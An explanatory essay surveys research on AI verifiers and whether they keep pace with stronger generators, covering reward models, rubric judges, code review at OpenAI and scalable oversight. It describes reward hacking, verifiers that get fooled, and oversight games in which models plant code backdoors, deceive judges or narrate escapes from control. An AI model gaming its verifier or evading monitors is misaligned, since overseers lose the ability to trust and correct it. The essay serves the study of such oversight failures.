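# Can AI verifiers keep pace with the models they check?

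## What verifiers do and what keeping pace means

In AI development, a verifier is anything that scores a model's output or decides whether to accept it. Examples include a suite of software tests, a program that compares an answer with an answer key, a second model acting as a grader, and a proof checker. The model being judged is called the generator, or the policy in papers on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Developers need verifiers because people cannot read everything that models now write, and because reinforcement learning requires a verdict on each of many thousands of attempts.

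Generators have improved quickly, so a verifier that was good enough for last year's model may not be for this year's. But verifiers have improved too, often because developers build them from the same pretrained models, or base models, as the generators.

### How developers use a verdict

The simplest use of a verifier is to select an answer. The generator produces N candidates and the system submits the one the verifier scores highest (best-of-N), or it keeps sampling until the verifier accepts one (rejection sampling). Selection succeeds only if at least one candidate is correct and the verifier picks a correct one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the first condition can hold much more often than the second. Given thousands of attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer at least once on 98%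 of them, but a majority vote among its answers was right on only about 43%.

A verifier can also decide what goes into the next round of training. Developers let the generator attempt many tasks, discard the attempts that the verifier rejects, and train on the rest. The same verifier can both select outputs during use and filter training data. In the robot system of *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), the verifier scores several possible movements, the robot carries out the highest-scoring one, and successful runs become training data for a later version. Alibaba's Qwen Team tried filtering on long coding tasks in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). An evaluating agent inspected each generated codebase, and training on the ones it selected worked better than training on a random sample of the same size.

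In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict serves as the reward. The generator attempts a task several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes two main versions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between outputs, train a model to predict them, and use its score as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that model with a program that can check the final answer or run the code.

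A verifier's mistakes do more harm in training than in selection. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. In selection, a false positive spoils one answer. The Qwen Team explain in *The Verification Horizon* that in reinforcement learning, a false positive reinforces the wrong behaviour, while a false negative penalises correct behaviour.

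### Kinds of verifier

Executable tests run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. They take few resources to run, but they cover only the behaviour their author thought to test, so they can pass a faulty program. Simple rules for checking answers can also reject correct ones. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

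A reward model is a neural network that developers train to score a generator's output. They then train the generator to raise that score. Some reward models score only the final answer, and others score each step of the reasoning. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so developers often count a step as correct if a model continuing from it reaches the right final answer within a fixed number of tries. This method also counts a bad step as correct if the model happens to recover from it.

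Other verifiers write out their assessment before giving a verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that summarises the problems it finds in a mathematical proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They used the score as the reward for the model that writes the proofs.

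Rubric judges work criterion by criterion. For an open-ended question, say a medical one, the rubric lists things that a good answer does, with positive weights, and things that it should avoid, with negative ones. A language model then decides which of them apply to the answer. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, follow a common convention for turning these decisions into a reward:

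reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and −4. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and commits the fault described in the third scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

Proof checkers are the strictest kind of verifier. They accept a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and some apply the same standard to programs. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training with a reward centred on such a checker raised a generator's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out problems from DafnyBench, a benchmark of verified programming. But a checker certifies only that a program meets its written specification, which can be wrong or too weak. That paper's reward also included an integrity audit that took precedence over the checker.

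### The argument for optimism

A verifier made from a language model should get better when language models do. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) expect the "raw intelligence to increase in parallel" for OpenAI's coder and code reviewer, because both are the same underlying model with different tasks. On this view, the reviewer can keep pace without a separate effort to make it more intelligent.

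Better generators also produce better training material for verifiers. A weak generator's mistakes are often obvious, so a verifier learns little from them. Shao and colleagues describe a cycle in which the improving generator writes proofs whose flaws the verifier may miss on its first attempt, and those proofs become the verifier's next training examples. The cycle needs a way to tell which of the new proofs are wrong, which is much of the difficulty in the later cases.

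The idea of using one generation of models to help evaluate the next goes back at least to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training an agent on the reward model's score. That works only while the user can tell good results from bad ones. For harder tasks they suggested recursive reward modelling, in which the user trains a first agent, A₁, on something simple enough to judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading every draft would take far too long, so assistant agents help the user judge the drafts by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing the prose.

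The scheme rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Researchers now often use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. Leike and colleagues compared the assumption to a pattern in computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but confirming that a proposed trip does so is quick. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the training of the next. They argued that if one could bound this accumulation of errors, trust could pass from each agent to the next, as in a proof by induction. In their scheme, the user also gives feedback at every level, so training involves more human judgment than it would with a purely automatic reward.

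### Two worries

The first worry is that the generator learns the verifier's weaknesses. Tests, rubrics and reward models only approximate what the user wanted. Training pushes the generator towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well without doing what the task intended, which is called reward hacking. Leike and colleagues reproduce an early example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Continuing to train after higher verifier scores stop meaning higher quality is called overoptimisation.

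Language models show the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generators trained on the verdicts of weak rubric judges made gains that did not carry over to a panel of reference judges from several model families. A better judge would not remove the whole problem, because the paper also found cases in which strong judges using the rubric preferred answers that strong judges without it rated worse overall. The Qwen Team goes further, saying that no fixed reward function stays effective as the generator improves.

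The second worry is that a verifier may share blind spots with the model it checks, even without any hacking. A blind spot is a kind of error that the verifier misses however often it runs. For example, a coder that does not know about a certain security flaw will write code that contains it, and a reviewer made from the same base model may not know about it either. A shared base model lets both improve together but can also give them the same blind spots, so the argument for optimism is weaker than it first looks.

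Both worries apply when one model generates and verifies. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the model's verdicts on its own outputs are unreliable because both come from the same learned assumptions. A training step can also raise the measured reward just by making the verifier more permissive. The method therefore keeps training the verifier on labelled examples, so that the generator's tendencies do not come to define what counts as correct. Replacing a hacked verifier may stop the hacking for a while, but a replacement from the same base model may well have the same blind spots.

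### Three senses of keeping pace

The quality of a verifier's accepted outputs depends on the generator as well as on the verifier. The share of accepted outputs that are right is the precision:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here, p is the share of the generator's outputs that are correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. The top of the fraction is the share of all outputs that are both correct and accepted, and the bottom is the share of all outputs that are accepted.

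For example, a verifier might have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 when it checks a generator that is right 20% of the time. With a better generator that is right 60% of the time, the FPR might rise to 0.4 because the mistakes are harder to spot.

| Per 100 outputs | Weaker generator | Better generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 18 | 54 |
| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Precision | 69% | 77% |
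| Correct verdicts | 90% | 78% |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 90% | 60% |

The better generator raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 69% to 77%, which hides the decline in checking. The verifier now accepts four times as large a share of the wrong outputs, and twice as many of them in total.

Precision also limits what selection can achieve. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) note that if a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, the correctness of its answers converges to the verifier's precision. They call precision minus p the verifier gain. In the example, this gain shrinks from 49 percentage points to 17.

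False positives do rise in practice, in a way similar to the example. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with a stricter extended suite. Across 17 older models, the original tests' false positive rate rose with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar also tested 19 reward models. At a fixed passing score, 16 of them accepted wrong answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. Only 9 did once the passing score was reset so that each generator's correct answers passed equally often, which is about what chance would give. Part of an apparent decline in a reward model can therefore come from a badly set passing score, which is easy to change, while pass/fail tests have no such score to adjust.

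"Keeping pace" can mean three things: (1) the verifier's accuracy on the current generator's outputs does not fall; (2) the verifier still catches at least as large a share of the errors the generator makes; (3) training the generator on the verifier's score still improves the true quality of its outputs.

Accuracy in sense (1) is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it must be measured on the current generator's outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss many of the errors its own generator tends to make. An old test set can completely hide a decline in accuracy. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved if the verifier was left unchanged during training, but fell if both were updated together.

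Accuracy can hold steady while the catch rate in sense (2) falls sharply. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its right outputs and half of its wrong ones. About 90% of the verdicts are correct, as with the weaker generator in the table, but the verifier catches only half the errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found across 15 models that as generators got stronger, verifiers rejected a substantially smaller share of wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of right ones. For someone looking for security flaws, the catch rate matters more than accuracy.

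Sense (3) concerns what happens once the generator trains against the verifier, and it needs separate treatment for a simple mathematical reason. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) models training as a smooth process that always moves the generator's parameters along the gradient of J, the probability that the verifier accepts an output. J then changes at a rate equal to the squared length of that gradient, which is never negative, so acceptance cannot fall. This result doesn't determine whether the share of accepted outputs that are hacks rises, falls or stays the same.

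A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore an imperfect guide to its value as a reward. Plesner and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on the verdicts of different rubric judges, and measured how well those judges agreed with three frontier models used as references. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the references about equally well, each with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and TPR) of roughly 0.76. Training Qwen3 8B on Gemma's verdicts gave one of the strongest results, but training it on its own verdicts left it worse than before. The references are themselves models, so the finding that Qwen3 8B got worse also rests on a model's judgment.

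It also matters whether a verifier errs by accepting too much or by rejecting too much. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training runs against deliberately degraded verifiers, in which an exact verifier also scored every attempt. As the verifier's error increased, damage grew 2.3 times as steeply when the verifier accepted too much as when it rejected too much. The figure may not hold in other settings, because the runs used only 4-billion-parameter generators, one training recipe and one kind of task. The result does fit the worry about hacking, since a generator can exploit a wrong acceptance but gains nothing from a wrong rejection.

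To measure sense (3) directly, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring the generator's outputs twice at each stage of training, first with the training verifier and then with a panel of verifiers not used in training. A generator passes both checks if it has really improved, but only the first if it has just learned to satisfy the training verifier. But if the panel's members share a blind spot with the training verifier, they will pass the same wrong outputs. Catching those errors requires an outside label, a judgment that comes from neither the generator nor a verifier, such as a reference answer, an executed test or an expert's grade.

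## Whether stronger models are better at checking

The optimistic argument assumes that a model that gets better in general also gets better at checking. Researchers can test this assumption using outside labels. In most measurements, models that solve more problems also judge answers more accurately. But mistakes get harder to catch as generators improve, so a verifier can get better and still catch a smaller share of them. On at least one task that matters for AI safety, choosing between research proposals, most of the leading models of mid-2026 did no better than chance.

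### Learning to check without learning to produce

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proved that a language model can check answers that it has almost no chance of producing. This matters because a verifier that could only judge solutions to problems it could solve itself would be of little use against a more capable generator.

Their proof concerns implicit reward models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and an implicit reward model turns those probabilities into a score. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

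r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here, π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes y in answer to x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. One network therefore serves as both verifier and generator, and raising the score of a right answer also makes the model more likely to write it. If any kind of verifier had to learn to produce right answers, it would probably be this one.

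But the score depends only on how much a probability has changed. Suppose training raises the probability of a problem's only right answer from one in a billion to three in a billion and barely changes the probabilities of the wrong answers. The model now scores the right answer above every wrong one by about β·ln 3, but it will still almost never write the right answer. More generally, the theorem shows that an implicit reward model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if training multiplies the total probability of right answers by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). If the number of attempts the original model needed to find a right answer grew exponentially with the length of the problem, the trained verifier may need about as many.

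Razin and colleagues tested this on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the round-trip problem that Leike and colleagues had used as an analogy. They gave the small model Pythia-1B descriptions of networks, each with two orderings of the network's points, only one of which was a valid round trip. After training, the implicit reward model ranked the valid trip higher in 99.3% of new cases. A conventional reward model, which adds a separate scoring layer to the same network, did so in 98.0%. When the implicit reward model had to write a round trip itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

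The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that training will usually find one. The experiment also relied on correctly labelled pairs, which are easy to create for this puzzle but hard to create for most work that people want checked. A verifier can also score well for shallow reasons. The paper's main finding is that implicit reward models rely on the particular words in a response. Raising the score of one wording may leave the score of an equivalent wording unchanged or even lower it, and these models often did worse than conventional ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses.

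Models seem to learn to check facts before they can recall them, without any special training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, as with round trips, and an aesthetic one, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained models from four open families, at two sizes each, on ten paraphrases of every fact. During training, they asked the models both to state each fact and to accept or reject a proposed answer. All of the models could recognise the right answer before they could recall it. Recall usually caught up with more training, but the training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

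When the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed but recognition declined more slowly, which is good for checking. But when they changed the answer to a fact and trained the models on the new version alone, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training text had no statement that the old answer was wrong. New information in the real world often lacks such a statement too, so a verifier trained on it may keep accepting outdated claims.

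Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check a score, it accepted a true one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Recall and checking were both good for recent stock-index prices, which many sources report, and both poor for old lottery numbers. The advantage of checking over recall is therefore limited to facts that a model has seen, but not often enough to recall. The advantage shrinks as a model learns more about a subject, because recall catches up with checking.

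The results of such a test also depend on which wrong answers it uses. The researchers asked models whether a song had held a certain place in the American singles chart in a certain week. Models were worse at rejecting the song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A better generator will probably make more mistakes of the first kind, which are close to the truth and easy to confuse with it.

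### When the generator or the verifier gets stronger

Zhou and colleagues varied problem difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength separately. Each of their 15 models, from one with 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, served as both generator and verifier on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and everyday-language reasoning. The problems had known answers, which the verifiers did not see. Every generator attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the generators' average success rate. The verifiers then judged eight of each generator's answers to each problem, half of them right and half wrong where possible.

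On harder problems, verifiers rejected more of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. In the transcripts, verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, which may explain the extra rejections. A verifier that got the problem wrong would reject a right answer that differed from its own. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of right answers contained a mistake of this sort.

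The catch rate fell steeply with stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers made the comparison on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the fall is hard to attribute to the stronger model failing only on harder problems. Weak generators contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, while strong ones more often overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so their wrong answers read like correct solutions.

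Stronger verifiers checked answers more accurately, but how much more depended on the difficulty of the problems. Accuracy here is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Averaged over all problems, it rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve problems, as the optimistic argument requires. This trend came mainly from problems of medium difficulty. On mathematics problems that only 10–30% of attempts solved, accuracy levelled off at around 65% as verifiers became more capable, and on equally hard problems in the other two subjects it barely changed.

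A weak verifier can match a strong one when the strong one achieves little. Zhou and colleagues filtered the generators' answers with Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, with GPT-4o, and measured how much each raised the share of correct answers among those that remained. The two did about equally well on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators, but in those conditions neither raised the share by more than about ten percentage points.

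Filtering helped weaker generators much more than stronger ones. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points, but the lead fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Using a weaker generator with a verifier could therefore save money, but a fixed verifier may add less value as generators improve.

These models are old now, and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting question is whether generators' mistakes get harder to catch faster than verifiers improve. The experiment gives some reason to worry that they do, since replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o helped least when the generator was strongest. But it can't answer the question, because the researchers did not train any of the models specifically to check.

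### Grading the steps of hard proofs

Most of those problems had short answers that a model could compare with its own. A proof has no such answer, so the verifier has to follow the argument. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them step by step. Mathematicians graded 1,860 steps from 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours. They failed any step that relied on an earlier mistake or cited a result without justifying it properly, and passed 58% of the steps.

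The researchers then tested 29 verifiers on the same steps. The main score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct steps accepted and the percentage of wrong steps rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50.

| Verifier | Score on individual steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 |
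| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them, so their ranking is more informative than their scores. The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems. The weak verifiers failed by accepting nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. The human graders objected to this step, but an open verifier of middling strength accepted it.

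This weakness had not shown up on ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark built mostly from weaker models' work. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model trained to score steps of mathematical reasoning, scored 78.3 there at finding the first error in a solution, but only 37.3 on the same task with the new proofs. Its ProcessBench score was therefore a poor guide to how well it would check the work of stronger models.

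Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest for GPT-5 and Gemini itself to catch, and Claude Sonnet 4's were the easiest for all three models. This only loosely fits the pattern that stronger generators make subtler errors, because GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct than Gemini did, yet its errors were easier to find.

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models grade its own solutions. The share of steps a model graded correctly was nearly always higher than the share it had written correctly. They conclude that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a verifier that accepts every step without checking is right about all the correct steps and wrong about the rest, which makes the two shares equal. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

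Verifiers scored much higher when they reasoned for longer. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and the smaller gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. The researchers also tried using the extra computation to run gpt-oss-20B many times at low effort and take a majority vote on each step, but votes among 4 to 16 runs did no better than a single run. They think this is because checking a proof is sequential work, so repeated quick readings can't replace a careful one.

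Majority voting makes a verifier more consistent, which helps with errors it usually catches but hurts with errors it usually misses. Suppose a hurried reading has a 30% chance of catching a certain error. If 15 such readings are independent, the chance that a majority of them catch it is only 5%. A longer reading can have a better than 30% chance of catching the error.

Longer reasoning does not always help, however. In the factual tests, Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort left overall checking performance about the same and made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. A model can use reasoning to rework a doubtful step in a proof, but not to supply a fact it never learned, such as a basketball score.

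### Weak overseers and chains of them

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies models that try to fool the verifier, which nobody was doing in the tests described so far. It uses games between a Guard, which tries to keep control or find the truth, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. The paper examines how the Guard's chances depend on the difference in general ability between the two.

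Their method borrows the Elo rating from chess, which turns a difference in rating into a chance of winning. They had many models play each other in both roles, and from the results gave each model two ratings for every game, one as Guard (E_G) and one as Houdini (E_H). The Guard's chance of winning is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

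The researchers then related these ratings to general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assumed a relation in three pieces. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all and its rating is flat. Above that level the rating rises in a straight line, then goes flat again at some higher level because there is nothing left to learn, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. The researchers checked this assumption on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy and saw all three pieces, with some scatter among the weaker models.

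They then fitted such lines for four games that resemble oversight more closely. The percentages in the table are their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
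| Mafia | As five villagers, identify a secret killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has planted in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a narrated simulation | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at this gap the judge does barely better than picking a side at random, which would be right half the time. In the other games a random player almost never wins, so even the low success rates there reflect some skill. None of the four rates would be reassuring for a real safeguard.

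The third column is more favourable to the optimistic argument. In three of the four games, greater general ability improved the overseer's performance more than that of the system it was overseeing. In Backdoor Code, the exception, more capable Houdinis gained mainly by writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. But a Guard benefits from the faster improvement only if its own general ability is increasing, and the improvement doesn't remove a 400-point handicap.

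All four percentages already assume that the overseers work in the best possible chain. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, much as in the recursive scheme of Leike and colleagues. Each link has a better chance than one long jump would have, but every link has to hold, so the chances multiply:

P(success) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

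Whether this is worth doing depends on which side the game favours. Take a gap of 400 points, and suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. In one game, a Guard is rated 600 points above a Houdini of the same general ability. In another, the two are level. The formulas then give these chances of success:

| Links in the chain | Guard 600 points ahead | Guard and Houdini level |
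|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 9% |
| 2 | 83% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 2% |

When the game favours the overseer, adding a second link to the chain helps, but further links begin to do more harm than good. Otherwise, a chain only adds more places where oversight can fail. In some of the cases with larger capability gaps that Engels and colleagues calculated, the best chain raised the chance of successful oversight from about 5% to about 95%. Their work is a first attempt to quantify how errors accumulate, a question Leike and colleagues had left open.

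The numbers rely heavily on extrapolation. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards, so a 10% success rate for the Guard presumably comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the matches actually played. The researchers also measured single links and multiplied the results, which assumes that failures at different links are independent. If the overseers in a chain come from the same base model and share a blind spot, that assumption is false and multiplying gives the wrong result.

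The games also leave out much of what makes oversight hard. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive and were not trained against the Guard's verdicts, so the results don't cover what happens when a generator learns its verifier's weaknesses. The debaters always opposed each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The planted faults were in single short programs and were often obvious to a human reader. In the wargame, models only described escapes, which is very different from carrying them out, and a third model decided whether the escapes had worked.

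### Judging research proposals

Every test so far had an answer that people could establish, even if it took 500 hours of marking proofs. Much of AI safety research has no such answer, at least when someone must decide what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make such decisions. A model reads two proposals for safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred.

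Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. The final benchmark keeps only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

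Baig and colleagues estimated how well a human expert would do on these pairs by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, which gave 77%. A more common method, which counts only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. If checking simply followed general ability, they should have done better. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. But the gap between most of them and the experts is too large to be due to chance.

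Some of the failure has an identifiable cause. The researchers told both humans and models not to reward a proposal just for answering the question that prompted it, but the models still did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with the experts on well under half of the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question improved models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. These faults look correctable, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

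The test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. A model could in principle score badly by being right where the experts were wrong, though the filtering makes that less likely. Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had made a serious effort. By one reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web. The models also had no equivalent of the discussion that had made the humans' judgments more consistent. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but most of the other models did not consistently improve when they thought longer.

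Models do much better at a related task in which they can see results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Sherburn measured how much computing time for experiments each model needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human expert on each problem, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for its advantage of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Models may have done better in *TasteVal* because they could find out that an idea was bad by trying it, while models judging the safety proposals had to rely on their own opinion. But the two benchmarks tested different models on different skills, so they don't isolate the cause.

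## OpenAI's code reviewer, built on the same model as the coder

Code is easier to judge than a research proposal in one respect, because a reviewer can run it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this when it reviews a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase. Codex also writes pull requests, so the same model can write a change and review it. By October 2025, Codex was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day for outside users, as well as every one in OpenAI's repositories.

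### How the reviewer works

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for ChatGPT's code, from the same starting model as ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it worked on short pieces of code and sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist.

Most earlier review tools gave the model little more than the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. This is quick, but a change can look fine in the diff and still break something elsewhere. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to read the whole repository and run its code and tests. To evaluate this approach, engineers graded review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz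 and colleagues found that access to the repository and the ability to run code led to more serious problems found and fewer false alarms, and that training specifically for review helped further.

### When a comment is worth posting

OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. (A false alarm is an objection to correct code, so it is a false negative in the sense used so far.) The goal is for the reviewer to post comments that maximise

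P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the probabilities that the comment is right and wrong. C_saved is the cost that catching the bug avoids. C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, which the team incurs whether or not the comment is right. C_false alarm is the further damage a wrong comment does.

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 70% chance of saving an hour would save 0.7 × 60 − 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 27.5 minutes, on average, so the reviewer should post it. A comment about a confusing variable name might be 90% likely to be right but save only five minutes. It would lose 7 minutes on average, so the reviewer should leave it out.

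Rearranging the formula shows that a comment is worth posting when

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

With the same costs, the threshold is 33% for a bug that would waste an hour and about 4% for one that would waste ten hours. The formula therefore justifies some warnings about severe bugs even when they are probably wrong. But the reviewer has to estimate P(correct) itself. If it has a blind spot, it will put the probability near zero or never think of the bug, and changing the costs will hardly help. A review without comments may also mean that the reviewer had doubts but judged them not worth a developer's time.

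### Why OpenAI trains the coder with a different verifier

OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the automated checks it uses as rewards when training Codex to write code. Unlike the reviewer, those checks prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. They can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the developer wanted. The shipped reviewer has to work with incomplete specifications and each project's own conventions, and it loses developers' trust when it is wrong. An oversensitive reward also seems safer for training, because *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found that accepting too much did more damage than rejecting too much.

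Reward hacking is another reason to use separate verifiers for training and for developers. A coder trained against a single shared verifier might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate users and make review less useful. With two verifiers, the coder isn't trained directly against the one that developers rely on.

The separation is only partial, because Codex learns both to write and to review code. In a talk about the work, Trębacz warned that the model could avoid its own reviewer by default as a result. She also said the reviewer's training should not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code, since AI will write more and more of it.

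### OpenAI's evidence that the reviewer keeps up

OpenAI expects the coder and the reviewer to improve in parallel because they share a model. It also argues that reviewing takes fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Writing a correct change often requires a broad search for a solution, while showing that a change is wrong usually requires only guessing a few specific things that could go wrong and checking each. This helps most when the change has a bug that the reviewer thinks to look for. To approve a change safely, the reviewer has to rule out every serious bug, which can take much longer.

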